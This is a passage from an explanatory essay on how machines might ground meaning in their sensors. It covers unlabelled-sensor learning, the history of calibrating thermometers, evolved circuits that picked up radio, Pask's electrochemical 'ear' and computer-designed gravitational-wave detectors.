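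The connection depended mainly on a few attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. In a 12-layer model, the important heads were around layers 7 and 8. They carried information from "book" in the note to the point where the model predicted the spoken word. When the researchers switched off about seven of these heads, the model predicted the correct word less well, with average surprisal rising from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference.

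Wu, Ma and colleagues use "grounding" to mean that something in the model's surroundings causes it to expect the right word, through a mechanism that researchers can find and disable. In their first experiment, the surroundings were notes written by a transcriber. They accept that this can be seen as a study of how models bind symbols to one another, or relational grounding. They found the same kind of attention heads in models that received photographs instead of notes, although the effect was smaller. In those models, the heads carry information from part of a picture to a word. This shows how a picture can influence what a model says, but whether the word then refers to the object still depends on one's theory of reference.

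### What models still fail to see

Current models routinely accept images but do not always interpret them correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try.

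Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Models repeatedly made mistakes with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Another AI model sorted the errors by cause, and a second one found nearly the same share of perception errors. The 73 percent figure is a poor guide to how often models misread pictures in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong, and more than half of those questions had images.

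On the candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84 percent) and among the least accurate on mathematics and following procedures (76 percent). Models had the reverse order, with 83 percent on vision and 98 percent on mathematics and procedures. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of their scores is comparable.

More reasoning did not help much with vision either. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was allowed to reason at length, its score for getting a whole group of related questions right every time rose by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. Presumably a model that missed a mug when it processed the image cannot detect it by reasoning longer.

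These failures do not show that the word "mug" means nothing to the model. A model that counts five mugs instead of four has still picked out mugs, and a person with poor eyesight can make the same mistake. But a model that made such mistakes much more often than people do would fail T3.

Vision may be weak partly because models can often fit their training data using text alone. Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that disagreed. The models relied more on whichever source was more reliable, but they adjusted by only 11 to 82 percent of the ideal amount, and many answers copied the text. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar marked every training image with a visual tag that identified the robot's task. The model that controlled the robot never learned to use the tag, because the written instructions were enough to fit the training data.

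## Can a system work out what its sensors measure without being told?

When a model receives a picture, engineers have already specified which numbers come from neighbouring points of the scene. On the hospital ward, somebody has set up the software to read temperatures from a particular wire. Without this help, a robot's control program would receive a list of numbers many times a second, with no names, units or layout, and could send out other numbers with no information about their effects. How much could it infer about the robot's body and surroundings?

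### A robot with 29 unlabelled inputs

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, wrote a program and tested it on a simulated robot in a room six metres by four. The robot had 29 sensors. Twenty-four measured the distance to the nearest object in different directions, although one of these was broken and always gave 0.2. One measured the battery's voltage, and four formed a compass. Two motor signals set the speeds of the robot's left and right treads. The program started with only the information that it received 29 numbers and could send two, and that nothing changed when it sent zeros.

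1. **Wander.** The program picks a random pair of motor signals, holds it for a second, then picks another. After five minutes it has 3,000 readings from each sensor.
2. **Group the sensors.** For every pair of sensors, the program computes the average difference between their readings. It also compares how often each sensor takes each value. Two sensors are similar if they are close on both measures, and a chain of similar sensors forms a group. Neighbouring distance sensors often face the same wall, so the chain runs all the way round the robot and puts the 23 working ones together. The other six sensors remain on their own.
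3. **Recover the layout.** The program looks for positions that make the distance between any two sensors in the group match the average difference between their readings. An exact fit for 23 points can take 22 dimensions, but two account for most of the variation, so the program keeps two. The sensors come out in a ring, in the right order, with a gap where the broken one belongs.
4. **Find what the motors do.** Once it has the layout, the program can detect patterns moving around the ring. It tries 32 combinations of motor signals in many places and records the average movement that each one causes. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then finds a few basic patterns that approximate all the others when added together. The strongest is the robot turning on the spot, and the next is the robot moving forward.
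5. **Build new controls.** The program picks the motor signals that best produce each basic pattern. For turning, these drive the treads in opposite directions at similar speeds. For moving forward, they drive both treads the same way.

The program ended up with one control for turning and one for advancing, and got the same two controls on a simulated robot with a different kind of motor. It could then learn to follow a wall by keeping certain readings steady as it moved. It did this without ever learning that the 23 sensors measured distance.

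Pierce and Kuipers assumed that neighbouring sensors gave similar readings, that the motors had smooth and roughly proportional effects, and that nothing moved unless the robot did. The simulated sensors also had no noise. None of these assumptions is about walls or distances, so they arguably don't violate Taddeo and Floridi's ban on supplied meanings. But they often fail in real surroundings. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, later described the 1997 program as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem.

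### Measuring how much two sensors share

The average difference between readings is a poor measure when sensors report the same thing in different ways. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer in the same mouth show very different numbers, yet anyone who knows the conversion can work out either reading from the other. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani (2006), in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, therefore used a distance from information theory:

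d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X).

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about sensor X's reading once we know sensor Y's. The distance is zero when each reading determines the other, as with the two thermometers.

Take three sensors, A, B and C, that each show 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Whatever B shows, A shows the same with a probability of 0.9. C is independent of both. The uncertainty about A once we know B is

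H(A|B) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

H(B|A) equals H(A|B), so A and B are about 0.94 bits apart. Knowing C doesn't reduce the uncertainty about A, or the reverse, so one full bit remains in each direction and the distance is 2 bits. The table also includes a sensor D that always shows the opposite of A.

| Pair | Average difference | Information distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.94 bits |
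| A and C | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| B and C | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| A and D | 1 | 0 bits |

D is as far from A as a sensor can be by average difference, but the two are identical by information distance. However, information distance would also place a broken sensor that always showed 0 only 1 bit from A, closer than C, because a constant reading has no uncertainty. The measure works best when all the sensors vary about equally. Olsson and colleagues came close to this by sorting each sensor's readings into ten bins, with limits that kept the bins about equally full.

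They tested the method on a Sony AIBO robot dog that sat facing two cluttered desks. They reduced its camera image to 100 points and gave the program the stream of numbers from each point, but not the points' positions. The dog moved its head for five minutes. The program then scattered 100 points on a plane and shifted them until the distances between them matched the information distances as well as possible. The points formed a slightly distorted square grid. The average error in the distance between two points was 0.05, compared with 0.52 for points placed at random. The method also worked when some of the streams reported only red light, others only green and others only blue.

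The grid could come out rotated or mirrored because the data fit all of these versions equally well, much as the record of the three patients fitted several ways of assigning names. The robot could still use the map. It made each of eight head movements 50 times and recorded how the image moved across the map. The researchers then projected a moving picture on a wall, and the program had to choose the head movement that matched it. It chose correctly 75 to 80 percent of the time from two frames and 90 to 94 percent from ten, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

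People still made the exploration safe and informative. The researchers limited how far the robot dog could turn its head, because the neck is the part that breaks most often. In an earlier experiment, they put a robot in surroundings with only vertical edges. All the camera points in a column gave matching readings, so the map bunched them together. Even in principle, those readings could not show whether the points were in the same place. The map spread out once the robot had seen more normal surroundings.

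### Working out the dimensions of space

A program can also learn something about the space around it. If a lamp moves to the left, a robot can get its old view back by moving left too. But no movement will restore the view if the lamp turns from white to red. The mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed that our idea of space comes from the changes that our own movements can cancel.

To count these changes, let p be the number of independent ways the robot's inputs can change when only the robot moves. Let e be the number when only the surroundings change, and b the number when both do. A change that either side can produce appears in both p and e but only once in b, so the number of such changes is

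d = p + e − b.

In a simple example, an eye slides along a rail, facing a lamp that slides along a parallel rail and can also change colour. Moving the eye changes its input in one way, so p = 1. The lamp can change the input in two ways, so e = 2. When both move, the input can change in only two ways, because sliding the eye left has the same effect as sliding the lamp right. Subtracting this 2 from the sum of p and e gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is the correct number of dimensions for movement along a line.

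*Is there something out there?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) showed that a simulated organism could find this number without knowing how its inputs and outputs were wired. A follow-up by the same three researchers and a fourth, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, simulated a rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. The researchers randomly mixed the signals from 90 sensors into 300 numbers. The program controlled the head through another 300 numbers, also mixed.

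The head had 16 controls: six for its position and orientation, three for the direction of each eye, and two for each eye's pupil and eyelids. A pupil and its eyelids both only change how much light enters the eye, so they count as one, and p = 14. The surroundings were nine small lights that could each move in three dimensions, so e = 27. The program found p and e from its inputs, along with b = 35. This gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, which is the number of ways a rigid object can move in three-dimensional space, by shifting in three directions and turning about three axes. The program also found motor commands that moved the whole head in six independent ways, although each mixed shifts with turns.

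The formula counts every change the robot can cancel, including changes unrelated to space. If all nine lights could dim together, the rat could cancel the change by widening its pupils, and the formula would give seven. The simulation also held the lights still while the program measured the effects of its own movements. A robot in a busy room would have to separate those effects from everything else going on.

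*Is there something out there?* suggests that brains might arrive at the idea of space in a similar way. A later paper, *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, argues that this idea requires only changes that the organism can cancel, not a real physical space. The rat's head is an example, because its space existed only in the simulation's equations. The program found a real pattern in how its inputs depended on its movements, but a different cause could have produced the same pattern.

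### How to check a thermometer without a thermometer

None of these methods calibrates a sensor. Suppose two thermometers always rise and fall together, but only one has evenly spaced degrees. Each reading determines the other, so the information distance between them is zero and can't show which scale is even. Scientists had the same difficulty in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. The thermometers below all showed 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water.

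| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes on his book of the same name, gives the argument in four steps.

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
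2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. To do this we need a law that gives X for each value of Y, X = f(Y).
4. To test the law we would have to know the values of both X and Y, but we don't yet have a way to find X.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on another thermometer, by mixing hot and cold water. He assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, so equal amounts of water at freezing and boiling point should settle halfway between the two. On his scale, which put freezing at 0 and boiling at 80, that was 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. In 1808 John Dalton argued that De Luc's assumption was wrong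 and that his mixtures were hotter than he had calculated. They could not settle this without measuring how much heat water absorbs at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test, checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed because the glass also expands. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, mercury thermometers read 354 °C in ordinary glass and 360.5 °C in crystal. Two thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. The test assumes nothing about temperature except that a thing cannot have two temperatures at once.

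Agreement does not prove that air thermometers are right, since they could all share the same error. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault had no "unquestionable starting point". He even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in its thin tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the amount of air was small and the test depended on whether the final readings agreed.

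Scientists also improved measurements by using imperfect results to get better ones, which Chang calls epistemic iteration. The NYU notes describe an example from Daniel Fahrenheit's experiments with mixtures. The vessel warms or cools the mixture unless the vessel starts at the mixture's final temperature, which is what the experimenter is trying to find. Chang's solution is to start with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to that temperature and repeat.

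Suppose liquids at 0° and 100° would settle at 40° in a vessel that had no effect, but the real vessel contributes a tenth of the final temperature. The experimenter starts the vessel at 50°.

- First result: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41°
- Second result: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 41 = 40.1°
- Third result: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 40.1 = 40.01°

The error shrinks tenfold each time, even though the experimenter never knows the right answer in advance. The procedure removes only the error due to the vessel, so it would not correct a thermometer with uneven degrees.

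Physicists later refined the temperature scale itself by iteration. According to the NYU notes, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) wanted a concept of temperature independent of any particular thermometer. In 1854 he defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the same scale, and real gases behave almost like ideal ones. Physicists could therefore take readings from a real gas thermometer, use them to estimate how far the gas departed from ideal behavior, correct the readings, and estimate again.

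### What a machine could calibrate alone

A machine could run Regnault's test without knowing that its instruments were thermometers. It would put several of them in the same bath, heat it, and see which agreed. It could also use this test to find faults. A ward thermometer that showed 37.0 for a patient at 39.0 would stand out next to two good ones, though not if all three had drifted by the same amount. The machine would need a way to move the instruments or control the heat, because the test depends on giving them the same conditions.

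How far a system could get depends on the type of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a standard classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, which sorts scales by how we can change their numbers without losing information. Three of his types apply to temperature.

| Scale | What the numbers show | How a machine might get there | What is still arbitrary |
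|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things is hotter | An unmarked tube of mercury | Everything except the order |
| Interval, such as Celsius | Also which differences are equal | Instruments that agree, and laws that link them to other quantities | The zero and the size of a degree |
| Ratio, such as Kelvin | Also how many times hotter one thing is | Thomson's definition | The size of a degree |

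60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, not absolute zero. On the Kelvin scale, the hotter object is only about 10 percent hotter. A machine that discovered enough physics could work out this ratio for itself. But no experiment would give it a reason to make its degrees the same size as ours, because multiplying every Kelvin temperature by 1.8 leaves all the ratios the same.

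### Standards made from constants of nature

Until May 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. A machine could not have learned the exact size of a kilogram from text alone. Someone would have had to give it a weight that people had compared with the cylinder, directly or through a series of copies. The International System of Units now defines all its units by giving exact values to seven constants. The kilogram depends on the Planck constant, and the kelvin on the Boltzmann constant, which is exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

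In principle, people can now define their units for a machine in words and numbers alone. To apply these definitions, the machine would need a suitable laboratory and would have to recognise what they refer to, such as the caesium atoms used to define the second. In practice, most instruments are still calibrated through a chain of comparisons that leads to a national laboratory.

Defining the SI units by seven constants does not remove the human choice of units. Scientists chose the value of the Boltzmann constant to keep the kelvin the same size as before, which comes from the decision to put 100 degrees between freezing and boiling water. A machine working alone might set the constant to 1 and measure temperature in units of energy. Its physics would be just as good, and anyone who knew the constant's SI value could convert its results. The machine would probably never arrive at the constant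 that defines the candela, the unit of brightness, because it reflects how sensitive the human eye is to different colours.

A machine would also need to connect its measurements with human words. The simplest way is for someone to tell it that stream 12 is a temperature in degrees Celsius. But a machine that could read might work this out from what people have written, such as that melting ice stays at 0 °C and that afternoons are usually warmer than nights. If one stream rose every afternoon and levelled off whenever a camera showed melting ice, "temperature" would be a good guess. The machine could test the guess by heating something and watching the stream. People would still supply the word and much of the evidence for what it means, but nobody would have to label the sensor. This only works for quantities that the machine's sensors respond to. A machine with only a camera and sealed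 thermometers could read about magnetic fields but would have no stream that measured them.

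## Can a machine make sensors that its designers did not plan?

A machine with only a camera and sealed thermometers could measure magnetic fields if someone gave it a magnetometer. Could it make one itself? At least two devices have reportedly developed responses to signals that nobody had equipped them to detect. One was a dish of metal threads grown in the 1950s by Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The other was a circuit that was supposed to produce a steady tone but picked up radio signals instead.

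### Three classes of device

Peter Cariani (1998) divides a robot or an animal into sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as wheels or muscles) and a coordinating part that links sensor readings to actions. He classifies devices by which of these parts can change with experience.

- In a fixed device, none of them can. Most factory robots work this way.
- A device that adapts only its computations can learn new links between readings and actions, but it keeps the sensors it started with. The ward model belongs here, however long it trains.
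- A device that adapts its structure can also alter its sensors and effectors or build new ones. Evolution has done this to animals, for instance by adding colour vision and flight.

Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, compare a robot's basic readings and movements to the letters of an alphabet. Their example is the Khepera, a small research robot with eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings. A Khepera can learn to form new words from these letters, but only a device that changes its structure can add a letter.

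Cariani says that a device gains some epistemic autonomy when it determines the nature of its own inputs. It then depends less on its designer to foresee which features of the world will matter.

### What computation cannot restore

Cariani argues that if a designer leaves out a feature that a task requires, "no amount of computation on the provided features can correct the problem". Suppose the ward model receives only temperature and pulse, and two infections affect both in the same way. Two patients with identical readings will get the same answer whatever program the model runs, even if they have different infections.

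He illustrates the value of a new feature with a diagram of As and Bs plotted by two features. The letters are so mixed that no straight line separates them. Adding a third feature, whether a letter is plain or outlined, lifts one group above the other, so a flat plane can separate them. The toy example below has the same structure.

| Item | Category | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
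| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Among the first four items, no straight line separates the As from the Bs on features 1 and 2, but a program can still sort them by checking whether the two features are equal. Feature 3 makes the sorting easier but is not necessary. Item 5, however, matches item 2 on both of the first two features, so no program that uses only those features can put the two items in different categories. The argument is about this harder case, although the diagram of As and Bs illustrates the easier one.

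The argument applies to everything a sensor supplies, including its past readings. A thermometer cannot distinguish two fevers that are both at 38.9 °C now, but a record of its readings can if one fever returns every third day and the other never goes away. A device should therefore get what it can from its existing sensors before adding a new one. The new sensor also has to be useful. A coin toss for each item would add a feature to the table without helping to sort the items, so the device needs some feedback on whether a change has improved its performance.

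Cariani lists four ways to change what a device can sense.

1. It can put something between its sensors and the world. A Geiger counter turns radiation, which people cannot sense, into clicks, which they can hear.
2. It can act and observe what happens. A child who pokes an object learns something that looking at it would not have revealed. Most experimental science works like this.
3. It can build a new sensor. The immune system constantly produces varied antibodies, and multiplies those that bind well to an invader.
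4. It can bring a rich copy of the outside world inside itself and form new detectors for patterns in the copy. Cariani thinks brains may do this when groups of nerve cells become sensitive to a new pattern in the signals from the ear.

The first, second and fourth ways reuse existing sensors, and the fourth is limited by what the internal copy preserves. Building a new sensor is the most demanding way, and in 1998 Cariani knew of only one kind of artificial device that had done it, Pask's.

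### The evolved radio

The engineer Paul Layzell was trying to make a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell left them out and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for another way to set the rate. Bird and Layzell (2002) describe the result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*.

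The algorithm worked on a real circuit board with ten transistors and about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect them in different ways. For each candidate circuit, a computer set the switches, waited five milliseconds for the circuit to settle, and sampled the output 20 times over two milliseconds. It then gave the circuit a score, and recombined and mutated the switch settings of the better circuits to produce the next generation. The score was

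fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz,

and just a otherwise. Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the 20 samples. The constant k converts frequencies to volts, with 25 kHz worth 3 volts. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and the fraction falls below 1 when the frequency wavers. The 60 Hz limit prevented the hum of British mains electricity, at 50 Hz, from counting as oscillation.

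The following readings are invented, with a in volts, but they show how the formula works.

| Circuit | a | f | f_min / f_max | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady oscillator | 0.10 | 25 kHz | 1.0 | 3.10 |
| Amplifier of a fairly steady radio signal | 0.03 | 20 kHz | 0.9 | 2.19 |
| Amplifier of irregular noise | 0.03 | 20 kHz | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| Silent circuit | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Layzell rewarded strength separately because transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, and when he rewarded only oscillation in early trials, evolution had nothing to start from. With the strength term a in the formula, a circuit that merely amplified noise scored better than a silent one. But an amplifier that picked up a radio signal could also earn most of the score for frequency, because the formula does not depend on where an oscillation comes from.

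In 10 of the 20 runs, evolution produced a true oscillator within one percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their outputs were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling for the circuits to score well. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms allowed the circuit to respond to very faint signals.

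When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose, and the voltage fell again if the person was connected to earth. This confirms that the circuits were extremely sensitive to their electrical surroundings, but it is less direct evidence that the signals came from the computers. Switching the computers off would have tested that better, but the paper does not describe such a test.

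The true oscillators also depended on their surroundings in unplanned ways. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, although they worked again once the computer had reset the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. The circuits had evolved to use whatever was available in one laboratory, and circuits that rely on such details may not work anywhere else.

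### Pask's ear

Pask's device started with even less structure. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited electric current between them. *The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960) explains how the current built a network.

1. Iron comes out of the solution at a negative electrode and forms a thread along the path where the current is strongest. The thread sends out many fine branches, most of which dissolve.
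2. The thread conducts electricity much better than the solution does, so it works like an extension of the electrode and changes where the next threads grow.
3. Acid in the solution dissolves any thread that carries too little current. Threads therefore last only while current uses them, and they compete because the total current is limited.
4. When the network does what the experimenter wants, the experimenter increases the current. More threads can then grow, but nothing specifies where or in what form.

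Threads are slightly sensitive to vibration, acidity and many other disturbances. Most of these do not affect the current supply, and the network does not adapt to them. But if the experimenter adds current whenever the network responds to a vibration, then according to Pask the part that responded will be duplicated and enlarged until it becomes a specialised receptor. He thought the same threads could equally well become parts of a microphone, an acidity meter or a memory.

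Bird and Di Paolo (2008), in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, recount how Pask and his colleague Stafford Beer got the idea of growing an ear. One night in 1956 or 1957, they were cutting pieces out of threads and watching the gaps close when they wondered whether a network could also adapt to something it had never encountered, such as sound. They lowered a microphone from an upstairs window into Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask, watching the dish, announced, "It's growing an ear." He later trained a network to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone, which took about half a day. He also reported networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

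The surviving evidence for this is thin. Beer published his account of that night in 2001, more than 40 years later, and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the network. Pask continued the work at the University of Illinois, but Bird and Di Paolo say the experimental details are unclear and know of no independent replication. Bird and colleagues photographed a copper thread growing in a similar solution, which makes the growth easy to believe, but their photographs do not show a thread detecting anything.

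It is also unclear from Beer's story whether the threads themselves sensed sound. If the microphone's signal reached the dish as an electric current, people had supplied the sound sensor, and the threads learned only to respond to an electrical pattern. If sound shook the liquid, the threads were the sensor. The two tones were 50 Hz, the frequency of British mains electricity, and 100 Hz, twice that frequency, so a replication would have to rule out electrical interference.

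### What people supplied

Bird and Layzell call both devices epistemically autonomous, because experimenters did not restrict them to particular channels. People still provided almost everything else.

| | Evolved radio | Pask's ear |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Transistors, switches and a printed board | Electrodes and ferrous sulphate solution |
| Power | A laboratory power supply | A limited electric current |
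| Source of variation | An evolutionary algorithm | The growth and dissolving of threads |
| Criterion of success | The fitness formula | The experimenter's decision to add current |
| What nobody specified | That the tracks should serve as an aerial | Which threads should respond, and how |

Taddeo and Floridi count a reward set by a programmer as supplied meaning, so they would presumably say that neither device grounded anything by itself. But these rewards specified less than usual. Layzell's formula includes strength and frequency but not radio waves. He defined success without specifying what a circuit had to respond to in order to achieve it.

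The evolved radio was less clearly a sensor in the full sense. Evolution kept the aerial because it delivered an oscillation, and the circuit would have scored just as well with the same oscillation from any other source, so it didn't need information about the computers. Pask's network, by contrast, was rewarded for responding differently to different tones, so the reward selected for sensing. Pask's network is therefore the better example of a sensor, although the evidence for it is weaker.

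The two also differ in which part adapts. Once its switches are set, an evolved circuit is fixed and cannot make another sensor when its surroundings change. Only the full system of board, algorithm and scoring computer can do that. In Pask's device, the threads themselves kept growing and dissolving for as long as current flowed.

### Could a simulation have found the radio?

Researchers usually evolve robots in simulation, which is faster and cheaper than testing hardware. Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a novel sensor this way.

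1. A programmer has to write down how each simulated stimulus changes the state of a sensor.
2. The programmer includes only the parts of the environment that seem relevant, because otherwise the simulation would take too long to run.
3. The possible interactions between device and environment are therefore fixed in advance.
4. A sensor is novel only if the device, and not the experimenter, determines which disturbances serve as stimuli.
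5. So a simulated device cannot construct a novel sensor.

They conclude that a device can make sensors its designers did not plan only if it is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed roles and are sensitive to many kinds of stimulus.

Layzell's experiments offer some support. He simulated one of his oscillators with the small stray capacitances he expected in the real circuit, but the simulation did not oscillate. In an earlier experiment, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to earth. A simulation reproduced this once he added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, but he knew to add it only because he had already seen the effect in the laboratory.

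The third step is the weakest. A programmer can write down physical laws without knowing everything that follows from them. If a simulator computed the electromagnetic fields around Layzell's whole board, an evolutionary algorithm might discover that a copper track works as an aerial, even if nobody had labelled it as one. But somebody would have had to put a source of radio waves in the simulated room. The argument therefore shows that a simulation cannot reveal a channel to something its builders left out, but not that they must have foreseen every sensor found in it. Bird and colleagues are more cautious than the earlier paper, and call it undecided whether pure computation can generate new primitives, the basic letters of their alphabet.

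### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by a program

A search for better gravitational-wave detectors shows how much simulation can do. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by splitting a laser beam between two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the two beams combine when they return.

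In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari count more than 100 million ways to arrange lasers and mirrors for detecting gravitational waves, even with only ten optical elements. A program cannot try them all, and it cannot move gradually from one layout to the next, because a mirror is either there or not.

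The researchers solved this with a template, a grid of cells that each contain a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror set to let all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program could change the layout by adjusting numbers such as transparency, length and laser power. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers.

The program, Urania, is an optimiser, not a language model. It starts with thousands of settings, many of them random, and runs 1,000 searches at once. Each search adjusts the settings to make a simulated detector more sensitive. Urania keeps the improvements and removes elements that have no effect. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor.

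Urania found 50 designs that did better than Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. The researchers first had a computer tune more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each kind of signal, so that a design could do better only by having a different layout. In many of the 50 designs, a separate laser feeds each arm from the far end, which the researchers call unusual. One of these designs uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser.

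The best design for observing what happens after two neutron stars merge is 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect such events about 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large. These comparisons include quantum noise and laser noise. Krenn and colleagues analyse noise from heat separately.

Nobody had listed the new layouts in advance, so this result counts against a strong reading of the third step. But the researchers chose gravitational waves as the target and programmed their effect by making the horizontal and vertical distances vary in opposite directions. Urania could not have produced a detector for anything the simulator omitted. By Cariani's standard, it has no epistemic autonomy, because it never chose what to sense and its own inputs stayed the same.

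The search also produced designs that exploited gaps in its criterion, much as Layzell's circuits did. When Krenn and colleagues calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program often produced what they call pathological solutions, so they settled on 100 frequencies for each target. They also penalized designs that would send unrealistic amounts of laser power through the optics.

### Designing a sensor and building one

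Urania's output is a set of numbers. To detect a gravitational wave, people would have to make the mirrors, hang them in a vacuum and keep the lasers aligned. Most of the designs could use the kilometre-long vacuum tubes that people have already built for LIGO.

The evolved radio and Pask's ear, by contrast, came into being without anyone, or any program, having a design for them. People understood how they worked only afterwards, if at all. Bird and Layzell found it difficult to work out exactly how the successful oscillators functioned. Pask argued that a scientist studying his network would almost never know which variables it was sensing at any moment.

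A design can be copied and checked before anyone spends money on it, while a physical search can use effects that nobody has modelled. To get both advantages, a system would have to design an instrument, have it built, and revise the design if the real instrument did not behave as expected. Automated laboratories could do some of that work.

In *Metasensor*, Braccini (2024) proposes giving a robot many more sensors than it needs, to avoid having to manufacture new ones. Ideally, these sensors would respond to a very wide range of signals. One candidate measures electric fields at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 26.5 gigahertz. A layer of software would search for ways to interpret the signals and pass the results to the robot's existing controller in a form it already accepts. The robot could then take on a task that its original sensors did not suit, even if nobody could change its control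 program. Braccini leaves testing to future work.

A metasensor would resemble Cariani's fourth way of sensing, in which a device takes in a rich copy of the world and forms new detectors for it. It would also have the limits of any computation on supplied features. The electric-field sensor, for example, would miss a radio signal at 25 kHz. In practice, a robot with enough broadband sensors might seldom lack the information for a task, and the main difficulty would be finding that information.

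Very few machines have physically altered their own sensors. According to Braccini, most research on sensor evolution lets a program choose the number, position or range of sensors from a set that the designer provides. One exception is a robot arm that reshapes its tip by squeezing out a thermoplastic adhesive. Braccini considers the method expensive and too specific to one material and purpose to be much use elsewhere.

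## Can a system improve itself without new information from outside?

A language model can easily make its own training data, whereas very few machines can alter their own sensors. It can write questions, answer them, mark the answers and train on the results, all far faster than people could. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", because each new machine would be a better designer than the last. If a model improved every time it trained on its own output, such an explosion would need only computers and electricity from outside.

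### What a model cannot learn from its own output

The mutual information between two things, I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces our uncertainty about the other. The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem of information theory. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

We cannot learn more about X from anything computed from Y than we could have learned from Y itself.

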